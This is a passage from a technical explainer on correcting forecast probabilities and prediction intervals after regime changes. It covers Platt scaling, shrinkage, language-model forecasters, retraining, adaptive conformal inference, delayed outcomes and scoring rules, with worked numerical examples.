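Now suppose defaults rise to 35% because interest rates have jumped. The 600 borrowers with 5% forecasts have variable-rate loans, and the 300 with 20% forecasts have fixed-rate ones. The mix of applicants has not changed, but the variable-rate borrowers can no longer afford their payments.

| Borrowers | Old forecast | Corrected for the new base rate | Actual default rate |
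|---|---|---|---|
| 600 with variable rates | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 300 with fixed rates | 20% | 55% | 25% |

The correction raises probabilities most for the wrong group. It improves the expected Brier score from 0.305 to 0.278, but the lender could improve it further, to 0.228, by assigning every borrower a probability of 35%.

Only a third of borrowers still get a 20% forecast, so Lipton and colleagues' method would put the default rate at 10%, but the lender can see that it is 35%. This contradiction shows the lender that the method's assumption is wrong. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol* treats a changed base rate as one possible explanation among several and tests whether it fits the errors. However, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cautions that the failure of one attempted correction doesn't prove that the relation has changed.

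Correcting only the offset also assumes that the old forecasts were calibrated. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) reports an image classifier whose probabilities were miscalibrated even when the base rate had not changed, so the correction had to both rescale and shift them.

### Why ten outcomes are too few to fit a line

Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has ten new outcomes, five from forecasts of 20% and five from forecasts of 80%. Platt scaling fits a line with two parameters, which can pass through any two points, so it replaces each forecast with the frequency observed in its group. If two of the five events forecast at 20% happen, the correction turns 20% into 40%.

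There is a 33% chance that none of those five events happens, in which case the best-fitting correction turns 20% into 0%. There is a 55% chance that, in at least one of the two groups, either every event happens or none does. On average, correcting this forecaster's probabilities using ten outcomes worsens the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.192. Fitting only $b$ worsens it by about half as much.

The typical error in the corrected 20% forecast is 18 percentage points with ten outcomes, 8 with fifty and 4 with two hundred. These figures assume independent outcomes, but outcomes from one year often share a cause.

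Platt handled the extreme cases by replacing the outcome values 1 and 0 with $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ for events and $1/(N_- + 2)$ for non-events, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of each. With four events in ten outcomes, an event counts as 0.83 and a non-event as 0.125. A group of five outcomes with no events then gets a corrected probability of 12.5% rather than zero.

Advice varies on how many outcomes are enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a practitioner's guide to fast classifiers, recommends refitting on 50 to 200 labelled examples. It cites a study by Li and Yang in which 50 examples recovered most of the lost calibration. The advice depends on the model still ranking cases well.

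### Shrinking towards the long-run fit

A forecaster with a long record from before the change doesn't have to choose between the old correction and the new one. Shrinkage takes a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the new fit as outcomes accumulate. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give the new fit a weight of

$$w = \frac{n}{n+50}$$

where $n$ is the number of outcomes behind it. With 10 outcomes the weight is 10/60, or 17%, and with 200 it is 200/250, or 80%.

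Suppose the long-run fit is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the old forecasts needed no correction, but a fit to the new outcomes alone gives $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1.2$.

| New outcomes | Weight on the new fit | $a$ | $b$ | A 20% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 41% |
| 200 | 80% | 0.52 | 0.96 | 56% |
| Any number, without shrinkage | 100% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 66% |

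Averaging the parameters fails if the new fit's parameters are infinite, as they are when none of the events in a group happens. Tiwari and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty, $10^{-4}(a^2+b^2)$, to the log loss. Suppose none of the five events forecast at 20% happens and four of the five forecast at 80% do. With the penalty, the new fit turns 20% into about 0.1% instead of zero, and shrinkage then raises it to 9%.

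Whether 50 is the right constant depends on how much calibration changes between periods. If a single outcome estimates a parameter with variance $s^2$, and the true parameter varies between periods with variance $\tau^2$, the best weight for $n$ outcomes is $n/(n + s^2/\tau^2)$, so the best constant is $s^2/\tau^2$. For the offset $b$ and forecasts of 20% and 80%, $s^2$ is about 6.25. A constant of 50 is then right if $b$ typically changes by about 0.35, which would turn 20% into 26%. The rise in the base rate from 10% to 35% changed $b$ by 1.58. If changes of that size were typical, the best constant would be about 2.5, and ten outcomes would get a weight of 80%. A constant suited to ordinary variation therefore corrects forecasts too slowly after a large regime change, and a forecaster with good independent evidence of such a change should use a smaller one.

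### What the hybrid forecasting study found

Tiwari and colleagues used this weight to combine forecasts. They took 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions with an existing forecast from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical model, and asked whether adding forecasts from four language models would help. The models could not search for information or see the existing forecast. Tiwari and colleagues fitted one set of combining weights for all questions and another for each of nine sources, then shrank the second towards the first. (They call each source a "regime", so their results concern differences between sources rather than between periods.)

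| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single language model | 0.0946 |
| Existing forecast after Platt scaling | 0.0757 |
| Combination with one set of weights | 0.0743 |
| Combination with shrunken weights for each source | 0.0732 |

The final combination was 3.35% better than the recalibrated existing forecast (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%), even though the best language model alone was 25% worse. Shrinkage probably contributed little to this improvement. In separate comparisons, the shrunken weights scored about 0.0002 better than unshrunken ones, and recalibrating the combined forecast improved the score by a further 0.0007. Changing the constant from 50 also made little difference, since the best setting tested, with constants from 10 to 200, improved the score by only 0.0001.

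This is unsurprising, because most of the questions came from sources with hundreds of outcomes. By the end of the record, the market Polymarket had 1,904 questions, which gave its own weights 97% of the influence. Even the smallest source, Wikipedia, had 61 questions. Tiwari and colleagues also made no correction until 150 outcomes were available across all sources, so the study doesn't test the method on the ten or twenty outcomes a forecaster might have after a regime change.

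On 1,173 later questions, from February 2026 onwards, the combination improved the Brier score by 0.0023, but the confidence interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) included zero. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that shrinkage isn't guaranteed to adapt when a source's quality changes.

### A separate offset for each source

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, applies shrinkage inside the fit itself. The paper presents the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, a language-model agent that searches the web while updating a probability and a written summary of the evidence. Its hierarchical Platt scaling is

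$$p' = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b + \delta_s\big)$$

All question sources share the parameters $a$ and $b$, and each source $s$ has its own extra offset $\delta_s$. A penalty on $\sum_s \delta_s^2$ keeps each offset near zero unless the source has enough outcomes to justify a larger one. Each period could be given an offset in the same way, which would leave only one new parameter to estimate after a regime change.

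Murphy uses the offsets because the agent tended to be overconfident on some sources and underconfident on others. But an offset moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, so it corrects overconfidence only if most of them lie on the same side of 50%. Otherwise the source needs its own slope.

The measured benefits of calibration were small. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain, but preliminary results with Kimi K2.5 were better. Those results are on the Brier Index, $100\times(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}})$, where higher is better and one point equals about 0.006 on the Brier scale near an index of 70.

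| Gain in Brier Index with Kimi K2.5 | With the crowd's forecast | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Platt scaling | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Hierarchical Platt scaling | 0.98 | 1.80 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary Platt scaling. The gains were smaller with the crowd's forecast because, according to Murphy, the information it already provides leaves less to correct. Murphy also warns that the calibration results may be optimistic, because the data used to fit a correction could include the same question with a different date.

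### The square root of 3

A forecaster with no new outcomes could use another forecaster's correction. The AIA Forecaster, a language-model system that Alur and colleagues described in 2025, multiplies every log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, with no offset. This turns 60% into 67%, 80% into 92% and 90% into 98%. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) say in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that the system does this because language models tend to hedge their forecasts towards 50%.

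A fixed multiplier avoids the noise of fitting but can easily be wrong. Moving a forecast from 80% to 92% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 86% of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts.

Yuan and colleagues tested the multiplier on GPT-5.1 with web search, using 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026 by ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. The multiplier worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They don't report whether this difference is statistically significant. In the same test, averaging ten runs of the forecaster improved the score to 0.1417.

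The test can't establish that the correction no longer works because newer models hedge less, since the two systems also differ in other ways. The AIA Forecaster combines several runs, while Yuan and colleagues applied the multiplier to single forecasts. Suppose two runs start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen. Each run arrives at 80%, so their average is also 80%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify 94%. The average therefore needs a multiplier of 2. If both runs had found the same evidence, 80% would be right and the multiplier should be 1. A correction that suits combined forecasts can therefore make single ones overconfident, even if the model hasn't changed.

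The instructions may also matter, because Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the scoring would penalise overconfidence. Their questions also came from a different period. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to estimate the best multiplier for the old and new models using the same system and questions.

The result also isn't evidence against Platt scaling in general, since Yuan and colleagues took the multiplier from the earlier system and didn't fit $a$ or $b$ to their own forecaster. An offset might have helped, because shrinking all the probabilities slightly towards zero improved the score by 1.2%, which suggests that the forecasts were somewhat too high on average.

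### Recalibrating or retraining

Some changes require more than a correction to the model's final probabilities. Suppose a new treatment halves every surgical patient's odds of dying. A hospital can correct its old risk model by subtracting 0.69 from each patient's predicted log-odds. But if the treatment helps only younger patients, the model may rank older and younger patients in the wrong order, and no correction based only on its final probabilities will fix that. The hospital has to add age to the correction or retrain the model.

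Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared the two remedies on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and used it to predict defaults for each year from 2010 to 2018. They left one version unchanged, recalibrated a second each year on the previous year's loans, and retrained a third each year on the previous three years' loans. For recalibration they used isotonic regression, which fits a rising step curve instead of Platt's straight line. In the table, ranking is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repays.

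| Each year | Ranking | Average calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.1468 |
| Recalibrate | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.1449 |
| Retrain | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.1400 |

Recalibration improved calibration 87% as much as retraining did, but improved the Brier score only 28% as much. Most of the benefit of retraining came from better ranking. Some of that benefit may have come from larger training sets rather than more recent data, if the number of loans grew over the period.

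Recalibrating every year also made performance less steady. The average change in ranking and calibration from one year to the next was 0.042, compared with 0.032 for the unchanged model. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that the yearly correction overreacted to short-term noise, although the confidence intervals overlap with only nine years of data. Isotonic regression is more prone to overreacting to noise than Platt scaling because it is more flexible.

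They also tested a rule that intervened only when the data had shifted enough. It retrained once and recalibrated twice in nine years, and scored 0.1429. Assuming that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration, the rule cost 73% less than retraining every year. But they chose its thresholds using data from the same nine years, so a lender applying it in real time might do worse.

Recalibration also adapts faster than retraining. Suppose a regime changes at the start of 2014. For loans issued in 2015, a lender that recalibrates on the previous year's data uses only data from the new regime, but two of the three years in its retraining window still come from the old one. The retraining window contains only new data from 2017 onwards. In practice both take longer, because borrowers can default years after taking out a loan. A lender may have enough new outcomes to estimate an offset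 long before it has enough to retrain the model.

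## Prediction intervals that widen after misses and narrow after hits

Platt scaling corrects probabilities for yes-or-no events. For ranges, a forecaster can use conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the errors of past forecasts. It works with any forecasting model, but its coverage guarantee holds only if past and future cases are interchangeable. Adaptive versions drop this requirement and widen the interval after a miss and narrow it after a hit.

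### How past errors set the width

In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the forecaster fits a model to one part of the record, uses it to predict the other part, and ranks the errors by size. With $n$ errors and a target miss rate of $\alpha$, the interval extends on each side of the next forecast by the $k$th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 errors and a target miss rate of 20%, $k$ is 16. If the 16th smallest error is 2.5 percentage points, a forecast of 3% inflation gets an interval from 0.5% to 5.5%.

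The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the twenty errors. The interval contains the outcome if that rank is 16 or lower, so the probability is 16/20, or 80%. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, since a poor model gets wide intervals. For other sample sizes, coverage is at least the target and, if no two errors are equal, exceeds it by at most $1/(n+1)$, as Principato and Stoltz (2026) explain in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*.

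With three errors or fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no finite interval is guaranteed 80% coverage. A 90% interval needs at least nine errors, so a forecaster who discards everything from before a regime change has to wait for nine new outcomes before giving one.

Keeping the old errors, however, makes the intervals widen slowly. Suppose a forecaster has 100 normally distributed errors from the old regime when volatility doubles, which cuts the coverage of an 80% interval to 48%, as in the earlier example. If the forecaster adds each new error to the old ones, coverage rises to only about 51% after ten new outcomes and 66% after a hundred. In simulations from *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026), split conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 52% of outcomes after an abrupt change and 42% when the relation between inputs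 and outcomes drifted.

A forecaster who knows the form of the change can sometimes repair the method by reweighting the old errors. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that for arbitrary, unknown changes, only a weaker guarantee is available, about average coverage over the whole sequence of forecasts.

### Adjusting the miss rate after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method behind that weaker guarantee. The forecaster still takes the width from a ranked list of past errors but uses a working miss rate $\alpha_t$ in place of the target $\alpha$. After each outcome,

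$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is a step size that the forecaster chooses.

With a target miss rate of 20% and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and a hit raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore cancels four hits, and $\alpha_t$ stays level on average only if one interval in five misses. The table shows interval widths over a run of misses, measured in standard deviations of the old errors, assuming a long record of normally distributed errors.

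| Misses in a row | Working miss rate | Distance from the forecast to each limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.28 |
| 1 | 16% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 8% | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 0% | Largest past error, or unbounded |
| 6 | −4% | Unbounded |

The first four misses widen the interval by 60%. The fifth brings $\alpha_t$ to zero, at which point some implementations base the interval on the largest past error and others make it unbounded. When $\alpha_t$ is below zero, the interval is always unbounded, so every outcome is a hit. Each hit adds 0.01, so a forecaster whose $\alpha_t$ is −0.04 has to issue four unbounded intervals before it returns to zero.

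$\alpha_t$ can fall below zero even when the misses are not consecutive. If misses and hits alternate, starting with a miss, it does so at the thirteenth outcome.

### Why long-run coverage comes out right

Adding up the updates from the first outcome to the $T$th cancels all the intermediate values of $\alpha_t$:

$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Dividing by $\gamma T$ shows that the actual miss rate minus the target is $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1})/(\gamma T)$. This difference shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, as long as $\alpha_t$ stays within fixed limits.

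It does, because below zero the interval is unbounded and cannot miss, so the next step must be upwards. Above one the interval is empty and must miss, so the next step is downwards. No single step is larger than $\gamma$, so $\alpha_t$ always lies between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Therefore

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}$$

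The proof makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise. They could come from any number of regimes, or from an opponent who picks each outcome after seeing the interval.

But the bound is weak for short records. If $\alpha_1$ is 20% and $\gamma$ is 0.05, the right-hand side is $17/T$. After ten outcomes it is 1.7, which is uninformative because two miss rates cannot differ by more than 1. Guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target takes 340 outcomes. A forecaster who worries only about too many misses can use a tighter bound, $5/T$, since $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.20 and cannot fall below −0.05. That bound still takes 100 outcomes to reach 5 points, which is 100 years of annual forecasts.

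A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the intervals more erratic. Gibbs and Candès mostly used $\gamma = 0.005$, with a target miss rate of 10%, for data with thousands of outcomes. They tested the adaptive method on daily stock volatility against one that kept $\alpha_t$ fixed, with both using errors from the latest 1,250 trading days. The fixed method failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one kept coverage near 90%. They highlighted four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve they examined.

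Another test used county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election, with about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone to imitate election night. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's coverage again stayed near 90%.

The choice of error measure also affected coverage. In the stock data, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the volatility their model predicted for that day. When they used raw errors instead, the adaptive method's coverage swung much more widely around the target.

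### Coverage from useless intervals

A forecaster could meet an 80% coverage target exactly over the long run by answering "any number at all" four times out of five and giving an impossible range the fifth time. These forecasts would contain no information.

The adaptive method can behave a little like this. Suppose volatility doubles permanently, but the forecaster keeps using a long list of normally distributed errors from the old regime. The interval should then be twice as wide, which corresponds to a steady $\alpha_t$ of about 1%. With $\gamma = 0.05$, however, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 4 percentage points, which takes it past that value. If the interval is unbounded whenever $\alpha_t$ is zero or less, about 30% of intervals will be unbounded in the long run and the others will cover only 71% of outcomes, giving 80% coverage overall.

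*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) discusses this criticism, which it credits to Bastani and colleagues. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out and produce good coverage even if $\alpha_t$ never settles near the right value. Gibbs and Candès give evidence that their later version avoids this problem on real data. In the example, replacing the old errors with new ones would also help, because the right $\alpha_t$ is 20% again once the list describes the new regime.

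Principato and Stoltz describe the wider difficulty as a conflict between coverage and width. Most adaptive methods guarantee coverage for any sequence of outcomes but guarantee nothing about width. They cite a proof by Srinivas (2026) that no useful guarantee about width is possible against an opponent who can choose the outcomes freely. Principato and Stoltz's own method provides a width guarantee only if the outcomes are restricted.

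An obvious remedy for unbounded intervals is to cap them. Principato and Stoltz mention a suggestion to set the cap at twice the largest past error. Their theory then assumes that no future error exceeds the cap, because the proof of long-run coverage needs an interval that cannot miss. Forecasters have particular reason to doubt that assumption after a regime change.

The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that the next interval will miss. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) points out that anyone who has to act on each forecast, such as a company deciding whether to cut its electricity use before a possible price spike, needs that probability to choose between actions, so its method adds a separate correction for it.

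### Choosing the step size automatically

The best step size depends on how fast the process is changing, which nobody knows in advance. In their 2022 paper, Gibbs and Candès run eight copies of the method at once, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and use a weighted average of the copies' $\alpha_t$ values.

After each outcome, the method computes $\beta_t$, the miss rate at which the interval would only just have contained that outcome. If a copy's $\alpha_t$ was too high, its interval missed, and its penalty is $(1-\alpha)(\alpha_t-\beta_t)$. If its $\alpha_t$ was too low, its interval was wider than necessary, and its penalty is $\alpha(\beta_t-\alpha_t)$. With an 80% target, the penalty per unit is four times as large for a miss as for excess width. Copies with lower penalties gain weight, but a small share of the total weight is split equally among all eight each time, so a copy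 that has done badly can recover quickly when conditions change.

Gibbs and Candès tested this on simulated series in which the mean jumped by small amounts, then large ones, then small ones again. An earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues, which gives old and recent performance similar weight, was slow to increase its step size when the jumps grew and never reduced it when they shrank. The new method adjusted its step size in both directions, and its coverage was closer to the target. When nothing changed, it did slightly worse than the earlier method.

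But the new method has settings of its own, which Gibbs and Candès chose for stretches of 500 outcomes. That is about two years of daily stock prices, or 500 years of annual forecasts. A good step size also doesn't correct a list of outdated errors, which can matter more than the step size.

### Recomputing old errors with the current model

Most adaptive methods record each error when the outcome arrives and never revise it. After a regime change, the model may make several very large errors before it learns the new relation. Those errors stay in the record and keep the intervals wide long after the model has improved.

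Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, instead recompute the whole list after each outcome. They refit the model to the latest 250 cases and ask how large the error on each case would have been if the model had learned from all the others. Done directly, this would mean refitting the model 250 times per outcome. For some types of regression, though, the answer follows from a single fit:

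$$\text{error with case } i \text{ left out} = \frac{\text{ordinary error on case } i}{1 - S_{ii}}$$

where $S_{ii}$ measures how much the outcome of case $i$ influences the model's own prediction for that case. The formula makes recomputation practical but restricts the method to these regressions.

The comparison used simulated series of 1,000 outcomes in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed after the 250th. Both approaches used the same type of regression. The table shows average coverage and width over 50 runs for intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes.

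| Simulated relation | How the method adjusts $\alpha_t$ | Errors recorded once | Errors recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One fixed step size | 95.5%, width 4.13 | 90.5%, width 2.89 |
| Linear | Step size chosen online | 95.2%, width 4.16 | 90.4%, width 2.92 |
| Nonlinear | One fixed step size | 93.7%, width 2.63 | 90.3%, width 2.13 |
| Nonlinear | Step size chosen online | 93.5%, width 2.64 | 90.1%, width 2.15 |

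Recomputing the errors made the intervals 30% narrower in the linear case and 19% narrower in the nonlinear one, and brought coverage closer to 90%. Choosing the step size online made almost no difference. Three other regression models built for changing data, all with errors recorded once, also gave wider intervals than recomputing did.

On average, the ordinary methods' intervals were too wide. A forecaster who looked only at coverage might have thought them safe, but the extra width came from errors that the current model would no longer make.

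Jun and Ohn also predicted the share price of the insurer AIG from its previous ten values, using 3,000 observations on each side of 15 September 2008, when the financial crisis peaked. Coverage fell sharply and recovered gradually with the ordinary methods, but stayed almost constant with recomputed errors, and the intervals were hardly any wider.

The method helps when a model can learn the new relation from recent data. It should help much less if only volatility has changed, because the model's predictions for old cases then stay about the same, and the old errors remain small however often the forecaster recomputes them. If only ten of 250 cases have new outcomes, the refitted model will also mostly describe the old regime. Jun and Ohn acknowledge that using too many cases makes the intervals too wide and using too few makes coverage unstable.

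### Tests on economic series

To emphasize relevant past errors, Oancea's DRACP method gives an error more weight if it is recent, if the inputs at the time resembled recent or current ones, and if a statistical model assigns that period to the same regime as the present. The method also divides errors by their predicted size and adjusts $\alpha_t$ after each outcome.

The test covered 48 series, including inflation in the euro area and every EU country, US economic indicators and daily financial prices. The table compares seven methods on one-step-ahead intervals with a 90% target. The last two columns give each method's average rank across the series, one for interval score and one for interval width. An average of 1 would mean that a method had the best score, or the narrowest intervals, on every series.

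| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage on any series | Series below 85% | Score rank | Width rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 78% | 52% | 30 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Rolling window of errors | 84% | 66% | 24 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| PID control | 83% | 66% | 25 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Adaptive, one step size | 88% | 80% | 12 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| FACI | 88% | 81% | 12 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| SAOCP | 87% | 75% | 20 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
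| DRACP | 89% | 81% | 10 | 3.1 | 5.6 |

FACI combines several step sizes, much as Gibbs and Candès did in 2022. SAOCP combines copies of the method that run for different lengths of time. PID control adjusts the interval width directly in response to the latest miss, the total number of misses so far and the most recent change.

DRACP had the coverage closest to 90%, but its intervals were among the widest. SAOCP had the best interval scores, but its coverage fell below 85% on twenty series. An institution that publishes intervals as "90%" might prefer DRACP, while one that wants the best balance of width and misses would choose SAOCP. FACI comes close to both, and its difference in calibration from DRACP was not statistically significant.

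Identifying regimes contributed very little to DRACP's performance. When Oancea removed the method's components one at a time, the interval score worsened by 0.7% without the regime weights and by about 12% without the adjustment of $\alpha_t$. Holding the predicted size of errors constant also worsened the score by about 12%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the 2021 idea of adjusting $\alpha_t$ and from a standard way of scaling errors, which the other methods could also use.

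During the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, DRACP widened its intervals for Germany and Romania sooner than FACI did and stayed closer to 90% coverage. That is encouraging, but 28 of the 48 series are European inflation rates that went through the same surge, so they provide far fewer than 28 independent tests. Oancea also used revised statistics, which forecasters would not have had at the time.

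Part of the undercoverage came from the central forecasts. In the main test, Oancea trained the forecasting model once and never updated it, so the intervals had to compensate for an increasingly outdated model. With a simple linear model whose errors were typically half as large, SAOCP's coverage rose from 86% to 89%. As with a shift in the mean, a better central forecast reduced the need for wider intervals.

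### When outcomes arrive late

In 2021, Gibbs and Candès listed delayed outcomes as an open problem. An economist who forecasts inflation twelve months ahead each month learns the result of January's forecast the following January, after issuing eleven more.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse an update in which the outcome of one forecast adjusts the interval issued when that outcome arrives. With a delay of $\tau$ periods,

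$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

They show that this amounts to $\tau$ separate, interleaved runs of the original method. For monthly forecasts a year ahead, January intervals adjust only to the results of earlier January forecasts, February intervals only to February results, and so on. Each run has a twelfth of the outcomes, so the $17/T$ bound becomes $204/T$. After ten years and 120 monthly outcomes, the bound is 1.7, the same as for ten annual forecasts. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) splits the data the same way to handle delays.

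Such a forecaster adapts slowly. If volatility doubles and the old 80% intervals start to miss 52% of the time, each of the twelve runs lowers its $\alpha_t$ by an average of 1.6 percentage points a year. Reaching the right value of about 1% would take more than a decade.

The alternative is to keep a single $\alpha_t$ and update it whenever an outcome arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that long-run coverage still holds, with the step-size terms in the bound multiplied by the maximum delay. This method reacts faster but can overshoot badly.

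In the same example, the expected number of misses would lower $\alpha_t$ from 20% to about 1% within the first year, which is the right level. But the outcomes of the twelve forecasts issued that year, most with intervals that were too narrow, are not yet known. Their misses arrive in the second year and push $\alpha_t$ down to about −12%. As a result, the forecaster issues unbounded intervals for roughly two years, even though the first year's updates had already corrected the problem.

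A delay that is harmless for one series can be serious for another. El Halabi and Brandt propose dividing the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. A delay of ten periods is long if past errors remain informative for only three periods, but short if they do so for a hundred. In their simulations, this ratio largely explained the quality of the intervals when errors were correlated over time. When the process switched between hidden regimes, the ratio was a poor guide to overall performance, but it showed when adjusting the width for the current regime would still help.

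Oancea tested delayed feedback on the same 48 economic series, releasing each outcome to the methods only when a real forecaster would have known it.

| Steps ahead | Coverage of DRACP | Coverage of FACI | Coverage of SAOCP | Best average score rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 88% | 87% | SAOCP |
| 3 | 89% | 87% | 84% | SAOCP |
| 6 | 87% | 84% | 80% | FACI |
| 12 | 84% | 82% | 79% | Split conformal |

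At twelve steps, the two methods that never adjust $\alpha_t$, split conformal and the rolling window, had the best interval scores. DRACP kept the highest coverage but gave unbounded intervals for up to 17% of forecasts on one series. Its average scores exclude these intervals, which have infinite scores, and therefore overstate its performance.

*Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* recommends watching the inputs, which are available at the time of the forecast, and making only cautious updates when outcomes arrive, because those outcomes may describe a regime that has already ended. Watching the inputs can reveal a change in them, but detecting a change in how they relate to outcomes requires some known outcomes.

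Annual forecasters also tend to receive many outcomes at once. In the earlier example, ten of twenty 80% intervals miss because of a recession. Applying the update twenty times, with $\gamma = 0.05$, takes $\alpha_t$ from 20% to −10%, which makes all of the next year's intervals unbounded. Applying it once, using the year's average miss rate of 50%, takes $\alpha_t$ to 18.5% and widens the intervals by about 3%. Updating twenty times counts one recession as twenty separate pieces of evidence, while updating once barely changes the intervals. The forecaster has to choose something in between, using knowledge about the recession that isn't in the record of hits and misses.

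## Widening a forecast without making it uninformative

When a forecaster has too few new outcomes to estimate the new uncertainty, they have to rely partly on judgement to decide how much to widen the forecast. The right amount depends on how harmful each kind of error would be and which changes the forecaster thinks are possible.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues recommend the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated, which means widening only as far as calibration requires. They conjectured that following this principle leads to the ideal forecast, which states the true distribution every time. Whether that holds depends on how strictly calibration is checked, and they gave counterexamples for the usual checks.

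Forecasts that are too narrow in volatile years and too wide in calm ones can still look calibrated overall. Suppose volatile years, with a standard deviation of 4 points, alternate with calm years, with a standard deviation of 1. In volatile years the forecaster states an equal mix of two normal distributions with standard deviations of 4 and 2, and in calm years an equal mix with standard deviations of 2 and 1. The 80% intervals then cover 66% of outcomes in volatile years and 94% in calm ones, which averages 80%. The errors cancel in the same way at every other level of coverage, so overall calibration looks perfect. The 80% intervals are also narrower on average than the correct ones, at 5.7 points compared with 6.4, so a judge who looked only at overall calibration and sharpness would prefer these forecasts to the correct ones. They do worse on the interval score, where lower is better,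 with 9.5 compared with 8.8 for the correct forecasts.

*On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) reported that researchers were still looking for a definition of calibration strict enough to make the principle true. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) credits Tsyplakov with proving the principle in 2011 for autocalibrated forecasts. A forecaster is autocalibrated if the outcomes follow each distribution they state, across all the occasions when they state it. The forecaster in the example fails this test, because outcomes in volatile years are more spread out than the stated mix. But the test needs many outcomes for each distribution, which nobody has just after a regime change.

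*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) cites Mitchell and Wallis (2011) as dissenting from the view that sharpness should be a separate criterion, and *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) expresses reservations about using variance to measure sharpness. A forecaster choosing a width can avoid most of this dispute by using a proper scoring rule, which combines calibration and sharpness in one number.

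### Which error costs more

Every proper scoring rule gives its best expected score to the true distribution, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalise other forecasts. The table shows expected scores, where lower is better, for correctly centred forecasts of an outcome that follows a standard normal distribution.

| Score | Correct width | Twice as wide | Half as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
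| Interval score, 80% interval | 3.51 | 5.16 | 4.44 |
| Interval score, 95% interval | 4.68 | 7.84 | 8.88 |
| Continuous ranked probability score | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.42 | 1.74 | 2.23 |

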